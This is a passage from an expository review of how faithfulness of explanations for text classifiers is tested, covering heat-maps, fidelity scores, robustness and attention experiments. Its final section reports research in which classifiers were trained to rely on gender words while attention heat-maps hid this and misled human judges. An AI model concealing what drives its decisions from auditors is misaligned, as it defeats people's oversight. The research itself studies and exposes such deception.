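In their example, a model classifies texts and supplies a heat-map with each answer. The heat-map highlights random content words (words such as nouns and verbs, which carry much of a text's meaning) when the answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning, but users find the content words more convincing. They therefore accept answers with highlighted content words, reject those with highlighted punctuation, and do better than they would without the heat-map.

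Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 70 right. A user accepts a prediction if the heat-map highlights content words and reverses it if the heat-map highlights punctuation. If the heat-map highlighted content words for every correct prediction and punctuation for every wrong one, the user would get all 100 right. The table gives the results for two weaker patterns.

| | Content words for 90% of right and 40% of wrong predictions | Content words for 80% of right and 60% of wrong predictions |
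|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 63 | 56 |
| Right predictions reversed | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong predictions reversed | 18 | 12 |
| User's score | 81 | 68 |

In the first column, an explanation that gives no true information about the model's reasoning helps the user score 11 points more than someone who accepts every prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg are therefore right that better performance does not prove faithfulness. But the second column is a counterexample to their claim that "any degree of correlation" between plausibility and the model's performance will help the user. Content words still accompany right predictions more often than wrong ones there, yet the user scores 68, compared with 70 for accepting every prediction.

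The general rule is simple. Let a be the model's accuracy, p the share of right predictions shown with content words, and q the share of wrong ones. The user's score, as a fraction, is

ap + (1 − a)(1 − q).

The correlation is positive whenever p is greater than q. For the user to gain, however, the score must exceed a, which requires

(1 − a)(1 − q) > a(1 − p).

The user's reversals raise accuracy only if more than half of the reversed predictions were wrong. In the first column 18 of the 25 were wrong, but in the second only 12 of 26 were. This requirement becomes harder to meet as the model improves. If the model is right 95% of the time, punctuation must be more than 19 times as common among its wrong predictions as among its right ones.

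Jacovi and Goldberg's claim is easier to defend if the user rereads suspicious texts instead of automatically reversing the answer. Suppose the user in the second column rereads the 26 texts with highlighted punctuation and always finds the correct label. That corrects 12 errors and raises the score to 82. Rereading 26 texts at random would correct about eight errors, for a score of about 78. Any positive correlation between highlighted punctuation and errors would let this user correct more errors, on average, than rereading at random.

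Weerts and colleagues found signs of similar behaviour among real users. In their first experiment, 102 students each judged ten census records of people whom a model had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year. They decided whether each classification was correct, first without a SHAP explanation and then with one. Afterwards, they wrote that they had treated an intuitive explanation as evidence that the model was right, and had discounted the model's confidence when an explanation seemed odd. But their accuracy was almost the same, at 59% without the explanations and 61% with them, and a statistical test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points. Users can therefore rely on an explanation's plausibility without judging the model's classifications much more accurately.

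Jacovi and Goldberg go too far when they call user performance "unrelated to faithfulness". If a distributor sees "Lindqvist" highlighted in the review of the dull film, recognises the mistake and corrects it, a faithful explanation has improved the decision. But the distributor's score would be the same if a lucky pattern of commas had prompted the correction.

### How far the guidelines have spread

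In a 2024 survey of more than 110 explanation methods, Lyu and colleagues call the 2020 article "seminal" and restate all five guidelines. They consider it most important to name the property being evaluated, to exclude human judgement of explanations and to exclude gold labels, and they say researchers ignore these three guidelines most often. They also report that papers still frequently conflate faithfulness with other properties, above all plausibility. Lyu and colleagues submitted the survey in February 2023 and revised it that December, so it describes roughly the first three years after the guidelines appeared.

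Lyu and colleagues set the other two guidelines aside. They regard the warning about inherent interpretability as advice about a type of model, not about how to evaluate explanations, and they think the warning about user performance repeats the one about human judgement. These last two warnings overlap less than Lyu and colleagues suggest. In the main task, Weerts and colleagues asked the students whether the model's answers were correct, not whether the SHAP explanations were good. A researcher who excluded only opinions about explanations could still mistake better performance on such a task for evidence of faithfulness.

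In their survey, Lyu and colleagues also set stricter rules. They ask researchers to define faithfulness before testing it, instead of letting the test serve as the definition, and to state each test's assumptions and where they fail. They classify any comparison with human intuition as a test of plausibility alone, and add that in many such studies researchers do not say which property they are evaluating. As an example of the older practice, they describe a 2018 method that explains a prediction by pointing to similar training examples, and whose developers checked only whether the explanations fitted people's sense of what mattered.

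Later surveys, including Yang and colleagues (2026), treat the distinction as settled. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assesses explanations of language models "through the dual lenses of plausibility and faithfulness" and describes the tension between the two as well known.

Studies that adopt the vocabulary can still conflate faithfulness and plausibility. *RankSHAP* (2024) introduces a version of SHAP for models that rank search results and includes a study of 30 participants. In one task, participants used the explanations to put passages in order, and the researchers compared each order with the model's own using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. They call this score "Fidelity", although it depends on both how accurate the explanations are and how people interpret them. They also acknowledge that participants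 may have relied on their existing beliefs about the topics. Someone who knows a subject well might reproduce much of a sensible ranking without using the explanation.

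## Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

The most direct test of faithfulness would compare an explanation with the model's actual reasoning, but nobody can do this for most neural networks. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that researchers can look at a network's calculations, but these are too complicated for a person to understand. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, observe that anyone who had the correct explanation to compare with would already have solved the problem that explanations are meant to solve. Asking a language model to explain itself does not solve this problem. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that the reasoning behind such a model's answers is usually unknown too.

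Researchers therefore measure something they can observe, such as the model's outputs, and assume that it reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions behind the tests in use by 2020. They called these assumptions the field's "current working definitions of faithfulness" but did not endorse them, and they left it to later work to determine whether they are valid. Each assumption has clear counterexamples, but some tests rely only on the safer parts of these assumptions.

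### Models that predict alike

The **Model Assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Models that use the same process nearly always make the same predictions, because the same steps applied to the same input give the same output unless the model chooses partly at random. But two models can often make the same predictions through different reasoning.

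Jacovi and Goldberg derive two corollaries. The first, Corollary 1.1, is that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations of models that make the same decisions. If models that always make the same predictions use the same reasoning process, a faithful method should explain them in the same way. When a method explains them differently, at least one of its explanations must be wrong. Researchers have used this argument against using attention weights as explanations, by training a second model to copy the first one's predictions with different attention weights.

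The derivation depends on the doubtful claim, and two sorting programs show why the claim is false. Selection sort finds the smallest number in a list, moves it to the front, and repeats this with the rest. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the results. Both programs produce the same output for every list, but to sort 1,000 numbers, selection sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes fewer than 9,000. A method that described both programs correctly would have to give different explanations, so it would be unfaithful by Corollary 1.1.

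Neural networks can differ in the same way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines small networks trained to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2. Some place the numbers around a circle and add the angles. Others average the two numbers' positions and find the answer from the diameter on which the average falls. For example, 6 + 8 and 11 + 3 both equal 2 on a clock. The point halfway between 6 and 8 lies towards 7, and the point halfway between 11 and 3 lies towards 1, at the opposite end of the same diameter.

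*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that training settings can determine which procedure a network learns, and that one network can contain more than one. It proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers all of these procedures. Whether two networks reason alike therefore depends on how detailed the description of their reasoning is. In the least detailed description, both sorting programs put the list in order. The Model Assumption is then true by definition, but an explanation at that level adds nothing to a record of inputs and outputs.

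Some researchers ignore the internal steps on purpose. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) adopt a version of Corollary 1.1 as an axiom for attribution methods, which score the importance of each part of the input. They call the axiom implementation invariance, and it requires a method to give the same scores for two networks if their outputs are equal for all inputs. They argue that the scores divide the credit for an output among the inputs, and that how the network is built has no bearing on this. They also note that a network may have more adjustable numbers than it needs, so training could arrive at either of two sets of values that compute the same function. They consider it undesirable for the scores to depend on which set training reaches.

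This requirement is sensible for a score that measures how strongly each word affects the output. It fits less well with Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, which concerns the process that produced the output. It is also hard to apply, because nobody can check every possible text, and two classifiers that agree on 1,000 test reviews may disagree on the next one.

Another test relies only on the safe claim that models that reason alike predict alike. It follows that models that predict differently must reason differently, and a sufficiently detailed explanation should reflect this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and checked whether the explanations changed. If a method keeps giving the same explanations, it cannot be describing what the network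 learned. One unchanged highlight would prove little, since two very different classifiers might both rely on "dull" in a particular review, but unchanged highlights across many reviews would be hard to explain if the method were faithful.

### Fidelity as a score

By Corollary 1.2, an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from those of the model it explains. This applies most directly when the explanation can make decisions itself, as a rule list can. The corollary follows from the safe claim that models with the same reasoning process make the same predictions. If a rule list labels a review "negative" and the classifier labels it "positive", the two must therefore use different reasoning processes.

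Under a strict test, a single disagreement with the model would be enough to reject an explanation. Researchers usually count the disagreements instead and report the explanation's fidelity. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines fidelity by comparing the explanation's outputs with the original model's outputs rather than the correct labels, so a correct label counts as a disagreement if the model gave a wrong one.

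Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, applied this idea to a neural network that sorted newsgroup posts into four topics. They calculated which words mattered most to the network, simplified the posts accordingly, and fitted a set of if-then-else rules to the network's predictions. The rules reached an F-score of 0.80, averaged over the four topics. For each topic, this score combines the proportion of the rules' assignments that the network also made with the proportion of the network's assignments that the rules reproduced. These rules are unfaithful by the strict corollary, but the score shows that they imitate the network fairly well.

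A low score can reveal a serious fault. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned explanations into predictors and compared them with the original models. During development, a programming error reversed the direction of every LIME explanation, and fidelity fell below zero, which on the paper's scale is worse than always guessing the average.

A high score is harder to interpret. Treating it as evidence of similar reasoning assumes that models with the same predictions reason the same way, and the sorting programs are a counterexample. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from American courts, where judges use a proprietary program called COMPAS to assess the risk that a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS, found that race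 played a part in the simpler model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But in the data Rudin examined, age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of the predictions of one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond these correlations.

Rudin also warns that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Her example suggests that it may be wrong more often than that, because it can also give the wrong reasons when its predictions match the model's.

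The same problem affects a recent method called a natural language autoencoder. One network describes a language model's internal numbers in words, and another tries to rebuild the numbers from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the rebuilt numbers could match the originals very closely even if the two networks used each word as a private code for something unrelated to its meaning, in which case a person reading the description would learn nothing.

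Explanations such as heat-maps and sentences cannot produce predictions on their own. Jacovi and Goldberg treat forward simulation, in which a person uses the explanation to predict the model's output, as the equivalent test for them. The result also depends on the person, so a wrong prediction may mean that the person misread an accurate explanation.

### Similar inputs

The **Prediction Assumption** is that, on similar inputs, a single model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, so accurate explanations of those decisions should also be similar. An explanation method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs (Corollary 2).

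Jacovi and Goldberg add that dissimilar decisions should have dissimilar explanations. This assumes that similar reasoning leads to similar decisions, and the invented film classifier is a counterexample. It labels "Lindqvist has made a dull film about a slow summer" positive, with a sum of 0.6. If the critic writes "dull, lifeless" instead of "dull", the sum falls to −0.8 and the label becomes negative. The classifier does the same addition with one more term, and an accurate heat-map would change by only one word.

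Kindermans and colleagues devised a test in which researchers know that the reasoning has hardly changed. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from pixels with values between 0 and 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network whose first layer compensates for the change. For example, if a pixel has a value of 0.5 and a weight of 2, and the first network adds a constant of 0.1, the result is 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1. After the shift, the pixel is −0.5. The second network uses a constant of 2.1 instead, so the result is still 2 × (−0.5) + 2.1 = 1.1, and all later computation is identical.

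A gradient measures how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. At this first step it is 2 for both networks, and the gradient heat-maps in the experiment were identical. But some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, which here gives 1 before the shift and −1 after it. Their heat-maps changed in the experiment even though the predictions did not. When Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern to every image instead of subtracting 1 from every pixel, the pattern appeared in the heat-maps of several methods.

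This is strong evidence because the two networks share almost all their calculations by construction, as well as producing matching outputs. A defender of gradient times input could reply that the method measures each pixel's contribution relative to zero, which means black before the shift and white after it, so the two heat-maps would then measure different things. This reasonably defends the arithmetic, but a reader who does not know what zero stands for will still misunderstand the result. Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, has an explicit reference input. It passed the test of subtracting 1 with a black image as the reference and failed with a list of zeros.

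Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a more general test. They looked for the small change to an input that alters its explanation most. If E(x) is the list of scores that a method gives for input x, they estimate

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where x′ can be any input within a chosen distance of x and the double bars measure distance. If two inputs differ by 0.1 and their explanations by 0.5, the ratio is 5. No particular value counts as a pass, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the measure to compare methods. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a simple linear classifier but inconsistent ones of a neural network. In another experiment, an almost invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff lowered a network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet its gradient heat-map looked very different.

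The formula does not include the model's output, so it is stricter than Corollary 2, which applies only when the outputs are similar too. The output for the photograph hardly changed, but the model may still have reached it differently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable if the model is not. Suppose a classifier relies on background noise in one photograph but not in another. They think an explanation for debugging should include the noise, while one for understanding the subject should focus on features the model uses consistently. The second aim is legitimate, but leaving out something the model used makes the explanation less faithful.

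Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that several explanation methods, including SHAP, have a guaranteed minimum robustness. This minimum is lower when the model is less smooth, meaning that its output varies more between nearby inputs. Unstable explanations may therefore result from the model rather than the explanation method.

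Ju and colleagues showed that the reasoning can change while the label stays the same. They built a film-review classifier in which one part selects about a fifth of the words and the other assigns a label from those words alone, so the selection shows exactly what information the label is based on. They then replaced some words with others of similar meaning to find versions that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the reviews had a version whose selected words did not overlap with the original selection, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%. In these cases an accurate highlight would have to change completely, so by Corollary 2 the method that produced it would be unfaithful.

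These percentages come from a deliberate search for bad cases, so they do not measure how often ordinary rewording has this effect. Keeping the same label is also a loose requirement. As Ju and colleagues note, a two-way classifier with a random reasoning process would repeat its label half the time. A test that required nearly equal confidence might find fewer counterexamples. Ju and colleagues suggest making the model more resistant to small changes before testing explanations of it, and leaving out low-confidence predictions.

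With text, it is also hard to say which inputs are similar. A researcher can make a pixel 0.1% brighter, but no word is 0.1% away from "dull". The nearest substitute might be "slow", which means almost the same to a reader of film reviews. But the invented classifier gives "dull" a weight of −1.7 and "slow" only −0.1, so calling the Lindqvist film slow instead of dull raises the confidence in "positive" from 65% to 90%. Inserting "not" changes only one word but can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider robustness measures difficult to apply to language.

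Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest comparing only inputs already in the data, which avoids inventing small changes but gives a weaker test. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) uses translations instead. Its multilingual models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither. Zaman and Belinkov gave the models the same sentence pairs in English, Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, scored the importance of each word, and matched the words across languages. For example, they matched the English "8pm" with the German "20" and "Uhr", whose scores they combined. They then measured how well the word rankings in two languages agreed, with 1 for perfect agreement.

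The results varied widely. Gradient times input produces many numbers for each word, which a researcher has to combine into one. The method scored 0.72 when Zaman and Belinkov used the length of the vector these numbers form, but 0.06 when they used the average. LIME scored 0.04. The test also depends on the models. When Zaman and Belinkov added Thai, Swahili and Urdu, agreement was lower for the languages in which the models performed worse. A model that performs poorly in Swahili may process a Swahili sentence differently, and accurate explanations should then differ too.

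### Words that do not act separately

The **Linearity Assumption** consists of two claims about the input: some parts matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and the parts contribute independently. Neither is an "if and only if" claim. Corollary 3 is qualified: "Under certain circumstances, heat-map interpretations can be faithful." If every word makes its own fixed contribution, one number per word can describe the decision completely. Before the film classifier converts its sum into a confidence, it meets this condition exactly, so deleting "dull" adds 1.7 to the sum, whatever else the review contains.

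Erasure tests, including the scores known as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, assume that some words matter more than others to a model's output. Researchers delete the words that a heat map ranks highest and expect a large change in the output, or delete the lowest-ranked words and expect a small one. Treating the change after a deletion as the word's own contribution also assumes that words contribute independently of one another.

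Two words are enough to break independence. Suppose a model scores "not good" at −1, "good" at +1, "not" at 0 and an empty text at 0. Deleting "not" from "not good" raises the score by 2, and deleting "good" raises it by 1. If the contributions were independent, deleting both would raise it by 3, but it rises by only 1. No pair of fixed weights can reproduce these scores. The single words require a weight of 0 for "not" and 1 for "good", which would put "not good" at +1. An exact formula needs an extra term for the combination. If n and g are 1 when "not" and "good" are present and 0 when they are absent, the score is

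g − 2ng.

SHAP still produces a heat map for this phrase. Adding "good" to the empty text raises the score by 1, while adding it after "not" lowers the score by 1, so its average contribution is 0. The average for "not" is −1. These add up to the correct total, as SHAP guarantees, but "good" looks irrelevant even though deleting it changes the output. Scores that add up correctly therefore don't prove that the words affected the output independently.

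Jacovi and Goldberg called the criticism of this assumption justified, and it has since become stronger. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) studied the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They proved that a simple transformer cannot give every word a fixed weight and add up the weights, except in trivial cases. The proof uses a text that repeats one word. A transformer's attention weights sum to 1, so averaging identical vectors gives the same vector however many copies there are. The output is therefore the same for "dull" and "dull dull", whereas the film classifier's sum would go from −1.7 to −3.4. The proof leaves out word order, which real transformers use, but Leemann and colleagues found the same mismatch in experiments with practical models.

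This rules out an exact match but leaves open whether a heat-map can be a useful approximation. Leemann and colleagues suggest giving each word two numbers, one for its effect on its own and one for its weight relative to other words. Their model takes the weighted average of the effects. This handles "dull dull" correctly but not "not good", because a weighted average of 0 for "not" and 1 for "good" cannot be −1.

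Another approach is to score groups of words. In an example from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a classifier scores the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive, but hiding "never" makes the score negative. Methods that score words one at a time give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", so a reader might think the classifier treats "fails" as praise. SPEX identifies the pair "never fails" as the source of the positive score.

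A six-word sentence has 64 possible groups of words, counting the empty one, and each extra word doubles the number. SPEX remains practical for inputs of about 1,000 words because, in Kang and colleagues' experiments, a few groups accounted for most of the output. When they hid random parts of long inputs, SPEX predicted the resulting outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. They call this measure "faithfulness", but it compares only outputs, so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it is a fidelity score.

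## Experiments on attention weights

In the late 2010s, researchers often explained a text classifier by displaying its attention weights as a heat-map, assuming that the words with the largest weights were responsible for the output. In 2019 several groups tested this assumption in controlled experiments, mostly without human judges, so plausibility could not influence the results. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) and *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) found that the weights were unreliable guides to what had produced a prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) rejected part of the argument but confirmed some of the findings. All three papers mainly concern recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Transformers have since largely replaced these networks.

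### What the weights apply to

Jain and Wallace's main classifier first turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An encoder called a BiLSTM then reads these vectors in both directions and produces a new vector hᵢ for each word, which can carry information from the whole text. The attention mechanism gives each new vector a weight αᵢ. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Finally, the classifier calculates its output from the weighted sum

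Σ αᵢhᵢ.

A heat-map displays the attention weight αᵢ over the original word, but the classifier applied it to the vector hᵢ. To see why this matters, suppose a classifier reads "a dull film", and each vector is a single number, negative if it counts towards the label "negative". The table gives the classifier's confidence in "positive" when most of the weight is on "dull" and when most is on "film".

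| Encoder | Numbers for "a", "dull", "film" | Weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each word separately | 0, −3, 0 | 8% | 43% |
| Reads each word in context | −2.3, −2.5, −2.4 | 8% | 8% |

In the bottom row, the encoder has spread the information about "dull" across all three numbers. Moving the weight to "film" barely changes the output, but the heat map now highlights a word that expresses no opinion.

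### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the word's gradient, calculated with the attention weights held fixed. The other was the leave-one-out score, which is the change in output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 0 for unrelated rankings.

On IMDB film reviews, attention had an average correlation (tau) of about 0.37 with the gradient and 0.30 with the leave-one-out score. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.37 means that roughly 68% of word pairs are in the same order of importance in both rankings, compared with 50% by chance. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with the gradient was only about 0.1.

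The encoder seems largely responsible. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient on IMDB rose to about 0.65, or agreement on about 82% of pairs. They suspected that the BiLSTM was mixing information between words, as in the bottom row of the table.

Low correlations could also come from noise, since a long review contains many irrelevant words whose ranking means nothing. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that the same noise should weaken the agreement between the gradient and the leave-one-out score. Those two measures agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, except on one dataset. This is a good reply, but attention might still identify the few most important words correctly and rank only the rest badly.

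Serrano and Smith used an easier test of attention. They asked whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that the attention mechanism receives, regardless of which words those vectors came from. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible labels. Some applied attention to words and others to sentences. To remove a vector, Serrano and Smith set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, and recalculated the output.

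Serrano and Smith began by removing one vector at a time. Removing the most heavily weighted vector usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which supports using attention weights as a measure of importance. But in one group of classifiers that applied attention to sentences, between 84% and 90% of documents kept their label whichever of the two vectors was removed. This is only weak evidence against attention, because documents are often repetitive. A review with six complaints will probably still be classified as negative after losing any one of them, even if the weights rank the complaints perfectly.

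A better test was to keep removing vectors, starting with the one with the largest weight, until the label changed. If another ranking changes the label with fewer removals, the attention ranking does not identify the smallest set of vectors responsible for the decision. Serrano and Smith tried ranking the vectors by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 classifiers with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the documents. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

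This result holds even if the gradient is not a correct explanation, since any ranking that finds a smaller set shows a fault in the attention ranking. In classifiers without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. Like Jain and Wallace's results, Serrano and Smith's therefore show that attention is most informative when the encoder has not already mixed the words together.

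### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace also shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, leaving the rest of the classifier unchanged, and recorded the median change in output. One IMDB review included the complaint "a waste of time", and the classifier gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive. The heat-map highlighted "waste", but shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

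They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output nearly unchanged. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which runs from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. In simplified form, the search for alternative weights α̃ was to

maximise JSD(α̃, α), subject to |ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ ε,

where α is the original set of weights, ŷ is the output, and ε is the largest change allowed, set at 0.01 for text classification. For the review above, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output was still 0.01. Many other texts also had alternatives close to the maximum difference. Hospital records that the classifier labelled as showing diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them were such strong evidence that moving attention away from those words changed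 the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected first that attention weights are not free-standing parts of a model. Training adjusts the attention mechanism together with the other layers, but Jain and Wallace had replaced its weights with numbers that it might never produce. Jain and Wallace had also searched for replacement weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens (words and punctuation marks), so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's second objection was that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention may provide one explanation of a prediction without providing the only one.

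The first objection defeats the claim that a heat-map highlighting "was" explains some real classifier's decision, because nobody had shown that such a classifier existed. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights. But the shuffling experiment does not depend on such a classifier existing. If shuffling the weights barely changes the output, their exact distribution had little influence on that prediction, whether or not the classifier would ever produce the shuffled weights.

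### Four tests by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all by training versions in which every attention weight was equal. Equal weights lowered the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB reviews and from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records. On two collections of news texts, the difference was less than 0.01, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both from their later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

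This helps explain why shuffling the attention weights often had so little effect. The heat-maps are still unreliable as explanations, because a reader cannot tell from one whether the classifier would have done equally well without attention.

They next measured how much attention weights vary in ordinary training by training eight classifiers from different random starting numbers. On short film-review sentences, the weights were similar across classifiers. On records without a diabetes diagnosis, they varied widely, which makes Jain and Wallace's very different weights for those records less remarkable. Each classifier's weights could still faithfully describe its own reasoning, but a heat-map from one classifier doesn't show which words another classifier with the same design would rely on.

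The third test responded directly to the objection about free-standing weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second classifier, the adversary, to copy the original's outputs while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimised the loss

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b),

where a is the adversary and b is the original classifier. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the difference between their outputs, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between their attention weights. A larger λ gives the adversary more reward for using different weights, even if its outputs match less closely. The table shows some of the results on IMDB.

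| λ | Difference in weights (JSD, maximum about 0.69) | Difference in output (TVD) | Adversary's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
| 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |

At λ = 0.001, the adversary classified reviews as well as the original did, but with very different attention weights. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion with a real classifier that produces its own weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter nevertheless concluded that the earlier search had made attention seem much easier to manipulate than it is, since the search could find more distant weights with less change to the output.

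Finally, they tested whether the weights would help a simpler classifier that reads each word separately. They trained it with attention weights fixed in advance and, for comparison, with weights it learned itself. On IMDB, its F1 was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with its own learned weights, 0.905 with weights from the original BiLSTM classifier, and 0.700 with weights from the adversary. The adversary's weights also did much worse than the original ones on two of the other three datasets, but the two did equally well on the third, which contained anemia records.

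Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter, and that an adversary cannot easily imitate it. The first conclusion is reasonable, since the original weights helped a classifier that had no access to context. But the test measures whether one classifier's weights are useful to another, which is different from faithfulness. The adversarial weights came from the λ = 0.001 version, which scored 0.905 on IMDB. They worked well in that classifier, probably because its encoder had moved information between words, which the simpler classifier could not do.

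Wiegreffe and Pinter called Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing and did not try to overturn them. They also confirmed that very different attention weights can accompany nearly the same predictions, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". They did refute the stronger suggestion that trained attention weights are arbitrary.

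### Attention trained to look innocent

An adversarial model that only distributes its attention differently might not mislead anyone. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested whether a classifier could use particular words while producing a convincing attention heat-map that concealed their use. They trained classifiers to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, after removing most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons so that gender would help predict the occupation. A BiLSTM classifier was 96.4% accurate when the biographies included gendered words such as "she" and "Mr", and 93.3% accurate when they did not.

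When researchers penalized a classifier for attention to gender words, its accuracy stayed the same, but the share of its attention on those words fell from about 50% to less than 0.1%. In the heat-map, the classifier now appeared to ignore gender.

A second task showed more clearly that the classifier still relied on the hidden words. Pruthi and colleagues labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female according to their pronouns alone. A BiLSTM classifier got only 63.3% right when the pronouns were removed. The penalised classifier, which was given the pronouns, got every biography right while paying them almost no attention. Even when the remaining attention on the pronouns was set to zero, it was right more than 99% of the time, because the encoder had already passed the information to neighbouring words. A classifier without such an encoder fell to about 50% in the same test.

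Pruthi and colleagues then showed heat-maps for the occupation task to three graduate students. Each student saw 50 predictions from each of three classifiers and judged whether gender had influenced each one. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions. All three classifiers were about 96% accurate, an accuracy they could not have reached without using gender.

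| Classifier | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Trust in the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Adversary of Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalised for attention to gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

The students trusted the penalised classifier's heat-maps almost as much as the ordinary ones, and concluded that the classifier did not use gender. The other adversary usually put nearly all its attention on one uninformative word, which made the students suspicious. The three participants agreed almost perfectly, but they are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled. The misleading heat-maps also came from deliberate training, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces them. Because such training is possible, low attention on a word gives an auditor who did not train the classifier poor evidence that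 the classifier ignores that word.

### Assumptions and the word "plausible"

Experiments that look for different attention weights behind the same prediction rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg later called the Model Assumption, that the same predictions imply the same reasoning. Jain and Wallace needed it to argue that two different heat-maps for one output discredit attention as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter rejected it when they said that an explanation need not be the only one. Their trained adversary still counts against attention only if the assumption holds. Otherwise, the adversary might reason differently from the original model, and its weights might describe that reasoning faithfully. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that the test made sense only for people who want an explanation to show how the whole model links inputs to outputs.

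The correlation and removal tests rely instead on the Linearity Assumption, especially the idea that some parts of the input matter more than others. Pruthi and colleagues' pronoun experiment relies on neither assumption, because they made the labels from particular words and so knew the classifier had to use those words. This makes the experiment the clearest demonstration that attention can be unfaithful, although the classifiers were built to mislead.

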